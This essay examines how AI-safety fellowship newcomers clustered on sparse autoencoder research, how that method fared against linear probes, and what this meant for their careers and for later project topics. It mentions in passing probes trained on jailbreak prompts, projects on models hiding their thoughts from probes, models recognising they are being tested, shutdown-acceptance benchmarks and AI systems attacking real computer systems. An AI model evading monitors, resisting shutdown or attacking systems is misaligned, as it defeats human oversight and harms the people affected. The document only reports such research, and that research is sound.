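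Other newcomers questioned whether SAEs find a model's basic concepts. A team from the summer 2024 MATS cohort trained a second SAE on the features of the first and found that many broke down further. A feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The features a researcher finds therefore depend partly on the size of the SAE they choose.

### Tests against simpler methods

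A flawed tool can still be useful, so it matters more whether SAEs help with a practical task. Kantamneni and Engels, as MATS fellows in Neel Nanda's stream, ran the most thorough test of this by newcomers. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much better a researcher would do by adding SAE probes to five ordinary classification methods, including the linear probe. An SAE probe is a simple classifier that uses only a few of an SAE's features, 16 or 128 in most of these tests. For each dataset, the hypothetical researcher picks whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on new examples.

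With plenty of clean data, the SAE probe was the best choice on 14 of the 113 datasets, but having it available made the final results slightly worse on average. The team had expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where a small set of meaningful features might prevent a classifier from learning accidental patterns. It tried four:

- **Few examples:** as few as two for training. SAE probes gave no average improvement.
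- **Unbalanced classes:** between 5 and 95 per cent positive examples. Again there was no average improvement.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of them flipped. An ordinary linear probe did better on average.
- **Changed data:** for example, English training text and French test text. The linear probe usually did better here too.

One feature shows what went wrong in the last case. It had learned the English phrase "living room" rather than the idea, so it scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English but only 0.64 on French translations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

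Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues checked whether they had missed something by letting the SAE probe use features from the whole text instead of only the last word. Its win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent while the ordinary probe was still limited to the last word. When they gave the ordinary probe the whole text too, the SAE probe's win rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

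In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels wrote that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline, although they "really wanted SAEs to win". They had published more favourable results a few months before. A newcomer who stopped at the 19.6 per cent figure could have written an encouraging paper, and a crowd under pressure to publish may produce several such papers.

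Readers raised two objections. The first was that even a perfect SAE might do worse in this comparison, because SAEs are mainly meant to find unknown concepts. A reply said the results do mean little for someone who only wants to discover features, but that they weaken the hope that SAEs would be broadly useful. The second objection was that every test used the same layer of the model, which could favour ordinary probes if some concepts are clearer in other layers. The reply said this was a fair point but unlikely to make a big difference.

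Two other MATS fellows, Eoin Farrell and Yeu-Tong Lau, had already tested SAEs on a different task with Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. They tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a model by suppressing SAE features. This worked for some questions, but suppressing several features at once caused side effects similar to or worse than those of an existing technique.

### What senior researchers found

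Researchers outside the fellowships reached similar conclusions. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, appeared in January 2025, a month before the probing paper. It tests steering, which means changing a model's internal activity so that its answers include a chosen concept. Simple baselines did better at this than SAEs.

In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safeguards. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some of the test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous instruction.

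Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also got worse when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the model's real activity, so the SAE had probably lost some of the information the probes needed.

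SAEs did help the team discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts had different formatting, such as brackets at the end, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. The team fixed this before the comparison, so the linear probes may have benefited from the SAEs too.

Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field was "somewhat over invested" in it. They said their own results wouldn't have been enough for this decision, and they also cited three parallel negative results: AxBench, the probing paper and the biology paper. Two of the three were by MATS fellows, so newcomers' work contributed to a senior team's decision.

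However, this was not independent confirmation, because the papers shared authors with the Google DeepMind report. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on the report and the probing paper, and Conmy worked on the report and the biology paper. With the fellows' help, a small group of senior researchers tested more tasks than they could have covered alone. AxBench is better evidence that people outside that group would have noticed the problem.

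### Where the method stands in 2026

SAEs remain in wide use, but for a narrower purpose than many people hoped in 2024. Barez and colleagues describe them as a standard tool with systematic failures. Two training runs of the same SAE from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 per cent of the dictionary may never activate. Barez and colleagues recommend linear probes or other supervised methods when the concept is known in advance, and say SAEs were designed for open-ended exploration.

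The hope that an SAE's dictionary lists the model's true concepts has fared worst. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. In the conference version, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although their reconstructions captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Real models may be easier or harder to analyse than this data, but the result makes it difficult to treat good reconstruction, the target of so many newcomers' projects, as proof that an SAE has found the right features.

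Some of the criticism also went too far. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested SAEs on AxBench again with a better way to choose and label features. Their SAEs performed almost as well as the reference method, LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. The earlier poor results therefore came partly from picking the wrong features. However, their selection method uses labelled examples, and someone who has those can often use a simpler method.

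In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the results by arguing that SAEs may be weaker for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. One summer 2024 MATS project fits this description. Its fellows used SAEs to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person or film. Changing the activity along these directions could make the model refuse questions it was able to answer, or invent facts about things it didn't know. The project's paper has 68 citations, the most of the cohort's 11 SAE papers.

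Research on SAEs continued after the negative results. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a review of work from 2025, lists 44 papers on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs, more than in any of its 13 other areas. Newer tools, such as the transcoders behind attribution graphs, also use a large dictionary with few active features, so some of the skills and code that people developed for SAEs are still useful.

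### How much of this needed a crowd

The projects that mattered most were small, and not everyone on them was a beginner.

| Work | Published | People in a fellowship | Working with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs for language models | September 2023 | Cunningham (MATS) | Ewart, Riggs, Huben, Sharkey |
| BatchTopK | July 2024 | Bussmann, Leask (MATS) | Nanda |
| Feature absorption | September 2024 | Chanin, Wilken-Smith, Dulka, Bhatnagar (LASR Labs) | Golechha, Bloom |
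| Removing biology knowledge | 2024 | Farrell, Lau (MATS) | Conmy |
| Probing tests | February 2025 | Kantamneni, Engels (MATS) | Rajamanoharan, Tegmark, Nanda |

Engels had published on SAEs before the probing paper, and Chanin was a doctoral student who had worked on SAELens. Their work is therefore a better example of what fellowships produce than of what complete beginners can do.

Most of the newcomers' SAE work was new in the narrow sense that nobody had done the same project before. Judging by their abstracts, only two of the 11 papers from summer 2024, BatchTopK and Mutual Choice, proposed nearly the same thing. But three of the 11 were mainly new designs meant to improve reconstruction or reduce the compute it took, and much of that work now looks less useful than it did then.

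The crowd was also slow to make the obvious comparison between SAEs and linear probes. Linear probes were years older than SAEs for language models, and researchers could have run a small test in late 2023. Yet when Kantamneni and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2025, they knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task, one of which was the biology project. The delay was probably because too few of the dozens of people working on SAEs chose that question.

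The three fault-finding projects in the table involved eight fellows, far fewer than the 18 to 30 who worked on SAEs in one MATS cohort. Eight people could therefore have found the same faults if they had chosen the right questions. The best argument for a crowd is that nobody knew in advance which projects would find faults.

Suppose each team, choosing its own project, has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a serious fault within six months. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 34 per cent with four teams (1 − 0.9⁴) and 72 per cent with 12. Now suppose a programme asks two teams to compare the method with the best simple alternative, and this raises each team's chance to 50 per cent. The chance that at least one of the two succeeds is 75 per cent, slightly better than with the 12. These percentages are invented, but the choice of project can easily matter more than the number of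 teams.

A smaller group would probably have found the main faults by early 2025, provided it had the same tools and at least one team testing them. AxBench appeared before the probing paper, and Nanda was already due to discuss the biggest problems with SAEs in a conference talk in late 2024. Absorption is less certain, because the toy example is simple enough for one person to find, but without the LASR team it might have taken months longer for someone to look. On this evidence, the first ten or so people added a good deal, but by the summer of 2024 a fortieth person probably added much less.

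Citations are a rough way to compare the SAE papers with other work. In the summer 2024 cohort, the median SAE paper has 34 citations by MATS's count, compared with 13 for the other 24 papers. Some of that gap exists because people working on a crowded topic cite one another. The cohort's most cited paper wasn't about SAEs. It showed that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activity, and it has 389 citations, compared with 346 for all 11 SAE papers combined.

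A proper answer would require a larger sample of newcomers' projects from 2024, across several fellowships and methods. It should include projects that never became papers. Two people who don't know each other's judgments could then record three things about each project:

- **Overlap:** whether someone else had reported the same result, or did so within six months.
- **Later use:** whether anyone outside the original team used the code, data or finding, and didn't merely cite it.
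- **Replacement:** how long it took for someone outside the fellowships to reach the same result, if anyone did.

If returns diminished as the logarithmic model predicts, later SAE projects should overlap more and be used less than the first few. They should also be used less than projects on smaller topics with equally experienced mentors. If the work needed a minimum number of people to be productive, use should rise at first as the group grows, especially for projects that relied on other newcomers' tools. The comparison would have to exclude citations and reuse by other SAE newcomers, since their number alone could make the method look useful.

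## Whether a shared method is a shared career risk

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research lower priority in March 2025, its senior members could move to other work without changing jobs. A newcomer whose fellowship ended that spring had to find a job with a CV full of SAE papers, and so did everyone else who had made the same choice. Such careers are correlated bets, because they rest on the same method and so tend to succeed or fail together. How much newcomers lose by making these bets depends on how closely a researcher's prospects follow the method's.

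### Thirty careers

Suppose 30 newcomers each have a 30 per cent chance of a lasting research job. On average nine of them will get one, whether they all work on one method or on 30 different ones. The choice of methods affects how far the result is likely to stray from nine. If N people each have a chance p of success, and the outcomes of any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the share who succeed is

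p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

If ρ is 0, one person's success is unrelated to another's, and if it is 1, they all succeed or all fail. The part divided by N shrinks as the group grows because individual luck averages out. The other part doesn't shrink, because everyone still depends on whether the same method works.

If outcomes are independent, the variance is 0.21 / 30 = 0.007, so the standard deviation is about 8 percentage points, or two or three people. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.21 × (0.5 + 0.5/30) = 0.108, and the standard deviation rises to about 33 points, or ten people.

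A correlation of 0.5 is very high, though. The table shows how each person's chance of a job would have to change to produce it. All the figures are invented, and everyone's overall chance is 30 per cent in each row.

| Each person's chance of a job | Correlation | Standard deviation of the share | Chance that three or fewer of the 30 get jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% whatever happens to the method | 0 | 8 points | 1% |
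| 40% if the method lasts, 20% if it doesn't (even odds) | 0.05 | 13 points | 6% |
| 76% if the method lasts, 7% if it doesn't (one-in-three odds of lasting) | 0.5 | 33 points | 56% |

In the middle row, everyone's chances halve when the method loses favour, yet the correlation between two people's outcomes is only 0.05. The correlation reaches 0.5 only if those outcomes depend almost entirely on whether the method stays in favour.

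Ana has no reason to prefer one row to another if she cares only about her own chance of a job. The field might have a reason, because it can't easily absorb 23 new researchers from one cohort and make do with two from the next. If the value of a cohort grows with the square root of the number who stay, the cohort in the bottom row is worth about 17 per cent less on average than the one in the top row, because the extra researchers in a good outcome add less value than the field loses by having fewer in a bad one.

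Ana should mind if a shared failure also makes her own job search harder. Twenty-nine people with similar CVs might apply for the same few jobs, although an employer may be less likely to blame her for a failure that many others shared. Both effects change her 30 per cent, which the formula takes as given.

### What the alumni surveys can show

In 2024, MATS surveyed people who had attended its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of those who replied, 49 per cent had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently.

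This is encouraging about fellowships, but we can learn almost nothing about SAEs from it. The survey's most recent cohort, from summer 2023, had finished its main programme by about the time Cunningham's SAE paper came out. The alumni replied in 2024, before the method lost favour, and MATS didn't break down the results by research area. People who had left the field also had less reason to reply. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents were, to 90 per cent, if all of them were.

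A smaller follow-up covers a more relevant group, scholars from the winter 2023–24 cohort, in which about half the talks featured interpretability. Thirty-six of them stayed for a four-month extension that ended in July 2024, and 18 of those answered questions from MATS about five months later. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, four were doing a PhD, and three had no job. Almost all the scholars surveyed at the end of the extension had hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so, though one person got a technical job outside safety at such a company.

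Three out of 18 is 17 per cent, but with so few replies the true unemployment rate could be from about 4 to 41 per cent. MATS collected these answers by December 2024, before AxBench, the probing paper and Google DeepMind's change of priorities, so the decline of SAEs can't explain why those three people were out of work. MATS pointed to a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research to industry, and in some cases weak technical skills. Many scholars had worried about job adverts that required three to five years of engineering experience. Newcomers evidently faced a serious career risk even while their method was popular.

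The summer 2024 cohort would be the most informative, because its SAE fellows who stayed for an extension were probably looking for jobs around the time the negative results appeared. MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, but among respondents it could match to a cohort, only 23 had summer 2024 as their most recent one. MATS split the results by cohort, not by research area, and warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

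Larger counts have the same gap. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, some in policy or journalism. He estimated that about 80 per cent of them were still working in AI safety, but said this was a rough figure judged by eye. In a January 2026 podcast, Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd also gave 80 per cent for MATS's 446 alumni, counting independent researchers with grants.

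An overall figure like Kidd's could hide heavy losses in one group. If all 18 to 30 SAE fellows from summer 2024 had left the field, the overall rate among the 446 people would be only four to seven percentage points lower than if those fellows had all stayed.

MATS already has much of the data it would need to find out whether fellows who share a method also share a career risk. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker with 584 entries for cohorts since winter 2023–24, linked to the fellows' applications. Someone could add the main method of each fellow's project and what that fellow was doing one, two and three years later. They would have to look up people who ignore surveys, since those people are the most likely to have left the field. They would then need to compare SAE fellows with others from the same cohort who had similar experience when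 they applied. Otherwise the fellows in Nanda's stream, who had passed an unusually demanding selection, could make SAEs look like a safer choice than they were.

One cohort would be too small to detect anything but a large difference in employment. If about 80 per cent of fellows normally find work, comparing 25 SAE fellows with 65 others would reliably detect only a gap of about 26 percentage points or more. One cohort also couldn't measure the correlation, ρ, because thirty careers on SAEs provide only one observation of what happens when a method loses favour. Estimating ρ requires data on several methods, including some that stayed in favour.

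### People who moved on

Joseph Bloom's career is one of the few public enough to trace. In *Independent AI Safety Research*, an update for his funders, he described four months in which he studied models trained on sequences of actions and then moved to SAEs.

Bloom's work has also changed since he joined the UK AI Security Institute. He once described his team there as "primarily a mechanistic interpretability team", but in his current profile he says it focuses on oversight, including how to audit models and catch them scheming. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 job advert for the team, still includes SAEs, but as one option alongside probes and activation oracles. It also lists work that doesn't need SAEs, such as building a benchmark for how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning.

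Nina Panickssery started with steering as a MATS fellow in summer 2023. She worked on a version that compares a model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one showing a behaviour and one not, and adds the difference to that activity while the model runs. According to MATS's *Nina Panickssery*, the resulting paper won an award at a leading language-processing conference in 2024, and she joined Anthropic after the programme.

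By late 2025, Panickssery wrote that her instinctive reaction to yet another discussion of steering was to "slightly cringe at the naiveté of the idea", since developers could train a model directly for the behaviour they wanted. She still saw a reason to continue such work, because some changes may be easier to express in a model's own concepts than in training data. According to her website, she now works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so her doubts about steering don't seem to have held back her career. She had also been a software engineer at Stripe before working on steering, and that experience didn't depend on the method's reputation.

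Whether she stayed in the alignment field depends on what counts as alignment work. She still works with safety researchers through several fellowships, but alumni in MATS's 2024 report who worked on pretraining at Anthropic classed their own jobs as AI capabilities. A newcomer's career can go very well while the alignment field loses some or all of their time.

Hoagy Cunningham's career benefited as SAEs became popular. His paper with colleagues on the method has more than 1,000 citations by MATS's count. Eight months after it appeared, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Cunningham was one of its Anthropic co-authors.

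All three started before the summer 2024 crowd, and all three are easy to find because they did well. Someone who spent 15 months on SAEs and then went back to their old job is unlikely to have a profile on MATS's website. These careers show that people can leave a method, but not how many do.

Interpretability jobs were also concentrated among a few employers. In April 2024, Anthropic had 17 people on its interpretability team and thought this was a significant fraction of all such positions (Anthropic, 2024). About 28 scholars in the winter MATS cohort had just been working on interpretability, more than Anthropic's whole team. A change in one team's plans can therefore affect many applicants.

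But the teams didn't all change their plans together. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind was giving up on understanding models completely. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson were developing a new kind of SAE in Anthropic's fellowship, and their paper *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* called SAEs a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour. Someone with SAE skills therefore still had somewhere to apply, which makes a correlation as high as 0.5 hard to believe.

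### What employers look for

Late in 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. His write-up summarises impressions, so it doesn't give the share of interviewees who held each view. He describes a field with many applicants and too few senior people to supervise them, so organisations look for people who need little supervision. They place the most trust in having worked with the candidate or in a strong reference from someone they know, and less in publications.

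A mentor's recommendation helps a newcomer whose method has gone out of fashion. If Ana has impressed her mentor, the mentor can still recommend her after both of them have stopped using SAEs. In MATS's 2025 survey, 21 alumni said the programme had helped them through a mentor's reference, 24 through professional connections, and 32 through research or technical skill. These figures don't separate skill with one method from more general skill.

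However, a mentor can only vouch for what they have seen. Employers told Teichman that a three-month project was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. If Ana took her question from her mentor's list and her SAEs from a public release, her mentor can vouch for her speed and care but has seen less of her judgment. Fellows in the same stream also depend on the same person's recommendation and free time, so their prospects would be linked even if they all used different methods.

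Moving to another area also takes different strengths. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* examined which applicants mentors ranked for summer 2026, leaving out Nanda's stream. In interpretability streams, an applicant one standard deviation better at mathematics had about three times the odds of being ranked, with other scores equal. In AI control and oversight streams, the results table shows little effect from mathematics, although the commentary describes it as a clear disadvantage. The strongest predictors in those streams were software engineering and soft skills, each of which raised the odds by about 60 per cent.

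These estimates come from small numbers, since interpretability mentors ranked only 41 of their 604 applicants, but they suggest that a strong SAE researcher might be an ordinary candidate for a control stream. Ana could probably carry over her habit of checking results against a simple baseline. Her linear algebra might help less, and she'd be competing with people who have spent years building software.

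### When AI does the experiments

Like employers in 2024, Teichman's interviewees most wanted iterators, who run experiments. But most of the technical organisations expected connectors, who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. They thought experienced engineers got more out of AI tools because they could tell when the generated code was badly designed, whereas junior engineers often accepted it.

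Kidd, by contrast, told Cognitive Revolution that amplifiers, who manage people and projects, would probably be the most sought-after type within a year or two. He thought iterators who didn't learn to manage people or AI systems would be left behind, although iterators were still the type most organisations wanted to hire. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) also reports shortages of research managers, executives and founders, but its list came from a conversation with Kidd, so it adds little independent support.

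Employers' forecasts deserve some caution, since MATS hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 interviews had held up when a reader asked. Still, the interviewees and Kidd agreed that running experiments that someone else has planned would become less valuable, and that is mostly what a newcomer with one well-practised method offers.

New methods also reach practical use quickly now. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* describes a system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model, whose writers used one tool based on activation oracles and another based on emotion vectors. The papers behind those tools came out in December 2025 and April 2026. A method can go from its first paper to use on a leading model in less time than a fellowship with a full extension lasts. Emotion vectors are closely related to the steering that Panickssery worked on in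 2023, so experience with an unfashionable method can become useful again, but people can't count on that when planning a job search.

For someone like Ana, the sensible course is to use her SAE skills to earn a good reference, then spend the extension practising the skills employers say are scarce. She could choose her own question, design a comparison that might prove her wrong, and check the work of the coding assistants that run it. If SAEs then became less popular, some of her detailed knowledge of how to train them would become less useful. Knowing only how to train SAEs would leave her in trouble even if they stayed popular, because an AI system may soon do that part of the job.

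Spreading newcomers over more methods would not protect them from automation or ease competition for places. Kidd estimated that applications to MATS were growing by 40 to 70 per cent a year, while the field was growing by about 25 per cent.

Suppose a programme splits the 30 newcomers in the example evenly across six methods, and the job outcomes of people on the same method still have a correlation of 0.5. If outcomes are uncorrelated between methods, the standard deviation of the share who get jobs falls from 33 to 14 percentage points. If common risks from automation, funding and competition create a correlation of 0.2 between people on different methods, it falls only to 24.

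## Where newcomer projects went in 2025 and 2026, and who moved them

A programme can spread newcomers over several methods only if it can change what they work on, and that depends on who chooses the method. If newcomers choose, the programme has to persuade them or admit different people. If they take what their mentors offer, the programme can change the mix by changing the mentors, but each stream will also switch topics whenever its mentor does. The decline of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a useful test of who chooses, because the mentor behind many of the 2024 projects publicly lost his enthusiasm for SAEs in stages.

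### A mentor changes his mind

In his 2024 rounds at MATS, Neel Nanda mainly wanted SAE projects. Early in 2025, while recruiting for the summer, he told applicants that he was less excited about SAEs and expected to diversify. His new list began with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Researchers understood these models so poorly that he welcomed careful experiments that used no interpretability tools. For example, a newcomer could keep the first few lines of a model's reasoning, have the model generate the rest again, and check whether it reached the same answer. Nanda also wanted work on model diffing, which compares a model before and after further training to find out what changed.

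He still accepted SAE projects. The ones he preferred measured faults in SAEs, tried to fix them, or compared SAEs rigorously with simpler methods.

By August 2025, when he was recruiting for the following winter, Nanda was fairly pessimistic about reverse-engineering models completely. He wanted projects on high-level properties of models and on practical uses of interpretability, and he cared less about which technique people used. He wrote that SAEs were useful, but that it was easy to waste effort on them when something simpler would do. Applicants could choose any interpretability problem for his 12-hour task, but he said he would be more excited by problems that matched his interests, and he supplied a long list of suggestions. Ana, the invented physicist, could still have sent him a study of which SAE features activate together, but it would probably have been a poor choice.

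In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had spent the past year moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". This meant working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and choosing those the team was best placed to solve. Nanda had already described most of this in his calls for applicants.

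### How quickly fellows could follow

Nanda's winter round shows roughly how long a mentor's new interest takes to become finished research. Applications closed on 29 August 2025, and the 12-week research phase ended seven months later, on 27 March 2026. Fellows could then stay for another 3 to 12 months to finish a paper or start a second. A stream can therefore change its topic in one round while papers on the old topic keep appearing for a year, so publication dates make the change look slower than it was.

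This can happen without any newcomer changing their mind. Suppose 400 people apply for eight places and only one in ten prefers the mentor's new topic. That is 40 people, or five for each place. The mentor can fill the stream with applicants who already wanted the topic, and to an outsider it will look as though newcomers had followed him.

Nanda's fellows probably followed him to some extent, because many arrived without a speciality. Five of the eight in his summer 2025 stream had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. People that new to the field have little reason to prefer either model diffing or SAEs until someone they trust gives them a reason.

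Fellows also influenced Nanda. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who ran the SAE probing tests, worked under him and may have taken their topic from him, since he had mainly been asking for SAE projects. Their negative result came out in February 2025, the same month that applications closed for his more varied summer round. It contributed to his doubts about SAEs and helped persuade his team to give them lower priority. Engels and Arthur Conmy, another former fellow, later co-wrote the team's new strategy with Nanda.

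Nanda's interests also affect people who never join his stream. For the winter round, he planned a five-week online phase for about 32 applicants, roughly eight of whom would go on to the research phase. In the previous round, five people who weren't selected for the research phase found other MATS mentors through the online phase. Nanda also helped eight to ten people, possibly including some of those five, write papers based on their short projects.

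These cases don't show how closely the topics of Nanda's fellows tracked his own. Finding out would require sorting every paper from each round of his stream since early 2024 by topic and project start date. New SAE projects should become rare within one round of his change of interest if he sets the topics, but should continue for longer, even among people who joined after the change, if fellows bring their own ideas.

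Other mentors give newcomers a similar choice. The MATS stream description *OpenAI Safety Team* lists topics from AI control to interpretability and security, but says most fellows will work on something that fits a mentor's ongoing research, so each fellow has a much narrower range to choose from.

### A count of 137 projects

SPAR's spring 2026 list gives a broader view, because each of its 137 projects has one or more topic tags. The list uses 29 different tags, 281 times in total. The table shows the eight most common. In the last column, each project counts once, split equally among its tags, so a project with three tags adds a third to each.

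| Tag | Projects | Share of projects | Share when each project counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 32 | 23% | 15% |
| International governance | 22 | 16% | 7% |
| Evaluations | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 14% | 9% |
| AI security | 19 | 14% | 6% |
| AI strategy | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| AI control | 15 | 11% | 5% |
| Behavioural evaluation of language models | 15 | 11% | 5% |

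The "alignment" tag describes an aim rather than a method, and it covers projects as different as a benchmark for whether models accept being shut down and work on the mathematics of reward functions. Mechanistic interpretability has the largest share of any method in the last column because seven of its 19 projects have no other tag. But evaluations are split between two tags, and 30 projects have at least one of them, compared with 25 that have either mechanistic interpretability or the related tag "developmental interpretability". Two of those 25 study why the same model gives slightly different outputs on different machines, which is interpretability only in a loose sense.

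When each project counts once, the effective number of tags is about 16. This isn't comparable with the 3.3 to 3.9 at MATS in winter 2023–24, because MATS used a few broad areas and SPAR uses 29 tags, some of them for biosecurity and law. A fairer comparison leaves out most of the policy work. Ninety SPAR projects have at least one of 11 technical tags, such as alignment, evaluations or AI security, and 21 per cent of those 90 are on mechanistic interpretability. The figure for talks at MATS in winter 2023–24 was 37 per cent, but the programmes are different, so the gap doesn't measure a decline.

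According to MATS's own figures, interpretability fell from 44 per cent of scholars' research in winter 2023–24 to 23 per cent of scholars a year later, after MATS had decided to reduce it. The trend is harder to follow after that because MATS's *Stream overview* sorts the winter 2026 streams into broad tracks such as "Empirical", "Theory" and "Policy and Governance". A fellow could switch from SAEs to AI control without leaving the empirical track. Pivotal's categories are just as broad. Its advertisement for fellows, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, puts all technical safety work under one heading.

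*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) is more useful for comparing programmes, because Garg labelled all the projects and mentor streams by research theme himself. He collected them from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg had been applying for AI safety positions, mostly without success, and came to see each fellowship project as a bet by senior researchers. The SPAR figures should be read the same way, because they show what mentors offered to supervise before any newcomer had chosen, not how many people joined each project.

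### SAEs lost more than interpretability did

Only four of SPAR's 137 projects name SAEs, and all four are among the 19 on mechanistic interpretability. In the MATS papers from summer 2024, 11 of the 17 on interpretability used SAEs. The SAE share of interpretability work was therefore 65 per cent in MATS and 21 per cent in SPAR a year and a half later. Randomly dividing these 36 papers and projects into groups of the same sizes would put four or fewer of the 15 SAE ones in the SPAR group only about 1 per cent of the time.

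Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the two programmes may always have differed. Some SPAR projects may also use SAEs without mentioning them, since the descriptions are only a few sentences long. But eight of the other 15 interpretability projects would have to be doing this for SPAR to match the MATS figure.

Mentors also use SAEs differently now. Only two of the four projects are mainly about SAEs or the sparse features they find, and one of those two is a new design for reasoning models. The other two would build AI agents to read circuits, which SAEs can help to map. Probes also appear in four projects, one of which tests whether models can hide their thoughts from probes.

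SPAR's list also gives a rough check on whether methods spread from MATS to other programmes. Eleven projects have a mentor who lists MATS as an affiliation, and SPAR asks MATS scholars to offer projects close to their existing research. If the many people who worked on SAEs in 2024 were passing the method on, SAE projects should be common among these 11. One is on SAEs and another is on a different part of mechanistic interpretability, both from the same mentor. The rest range from standards for securing data centres to audits that look for hidden goals. Eleven projects aren't a fair sample of what MATS scholars work on, but they show no sign of SAEs spreading this way.

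### Whether something else took their place

No single topic at SPAR comes close to the share that SAEs once had at MATS:

| Topic | Projects | Share of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out | 6 | 4% |
| SAEs | 4 | 3% |
| Linear or other probes | 4 | 3% |
| Evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested | 4 | 3% |
| Emergent misalignment, when training on one narrow kind of data makes a model misbehave elsewhere | 4 | 3% |
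| Inoculation prompting, a training technique meant to limit that spread | 3 | 2% |

The first row counts projects with SPAR's chain-of-thought tag and the other rows count projects that name the topic, so a few projects appear in more than one row. A topic would need about 43 projects to match the share of listed MATS papers that involved SAEs in summer 2024, which was 31 per cent.

Newcomers may now be clustering on a goal instead of a tool. Anthropic made a similar move after Google DeepMind turned towards practical problems. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

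He cited recent developments. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did it. Two teams that see the same incidents could reach similar conclusions independently. But a newcomer who wants to understand a model completely, whether or not that helps anyone soon, now has two fewer large teams to learn from.

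Researchers who share a goal can still use different methods. In June 2026, fellows at Anthropic were developing a new kind of SAE. Five months later, another Anthropic fellow and a colleague at the company questioned whether researchers needed to train a dictionary such as an SAE at all. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) went back to single neurons, which earlier researchers had thought too muddled to interpret. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by the text that activates them and by their effect on the model's output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods.

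That project would have been an odd proposal in the summer of 2024, when most interpretability papers at MATS used SAEs because people assumed that studying single neurons would not work. The project also compared its method with simple alternatives from the start, which SAE researchers had been slow to do.

### Mentors, tools, tastes and copying

Some topics are common at SPAR almost entirely because of which projects mentors offer, whether or not newcomers prefer those topics. Seven of the spring projects are tagged compute governance, which is about monitoring or restricting the chips used for AI. Five of them come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including four offered by one researcher, Aaron Scher. All three projects that mention inoculation prompting have a mentor from the Center on Long-Term Risk.

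The 19 mechanistic interpretability projects, by contrast, come from 18 mentors or teams, including university groups, companies and independent researchers, so one mentor's taste can't explain why there are so many. Perhaps these people learned from the same courses and use the same software, or perhaps they each decided on their own that the work is important.

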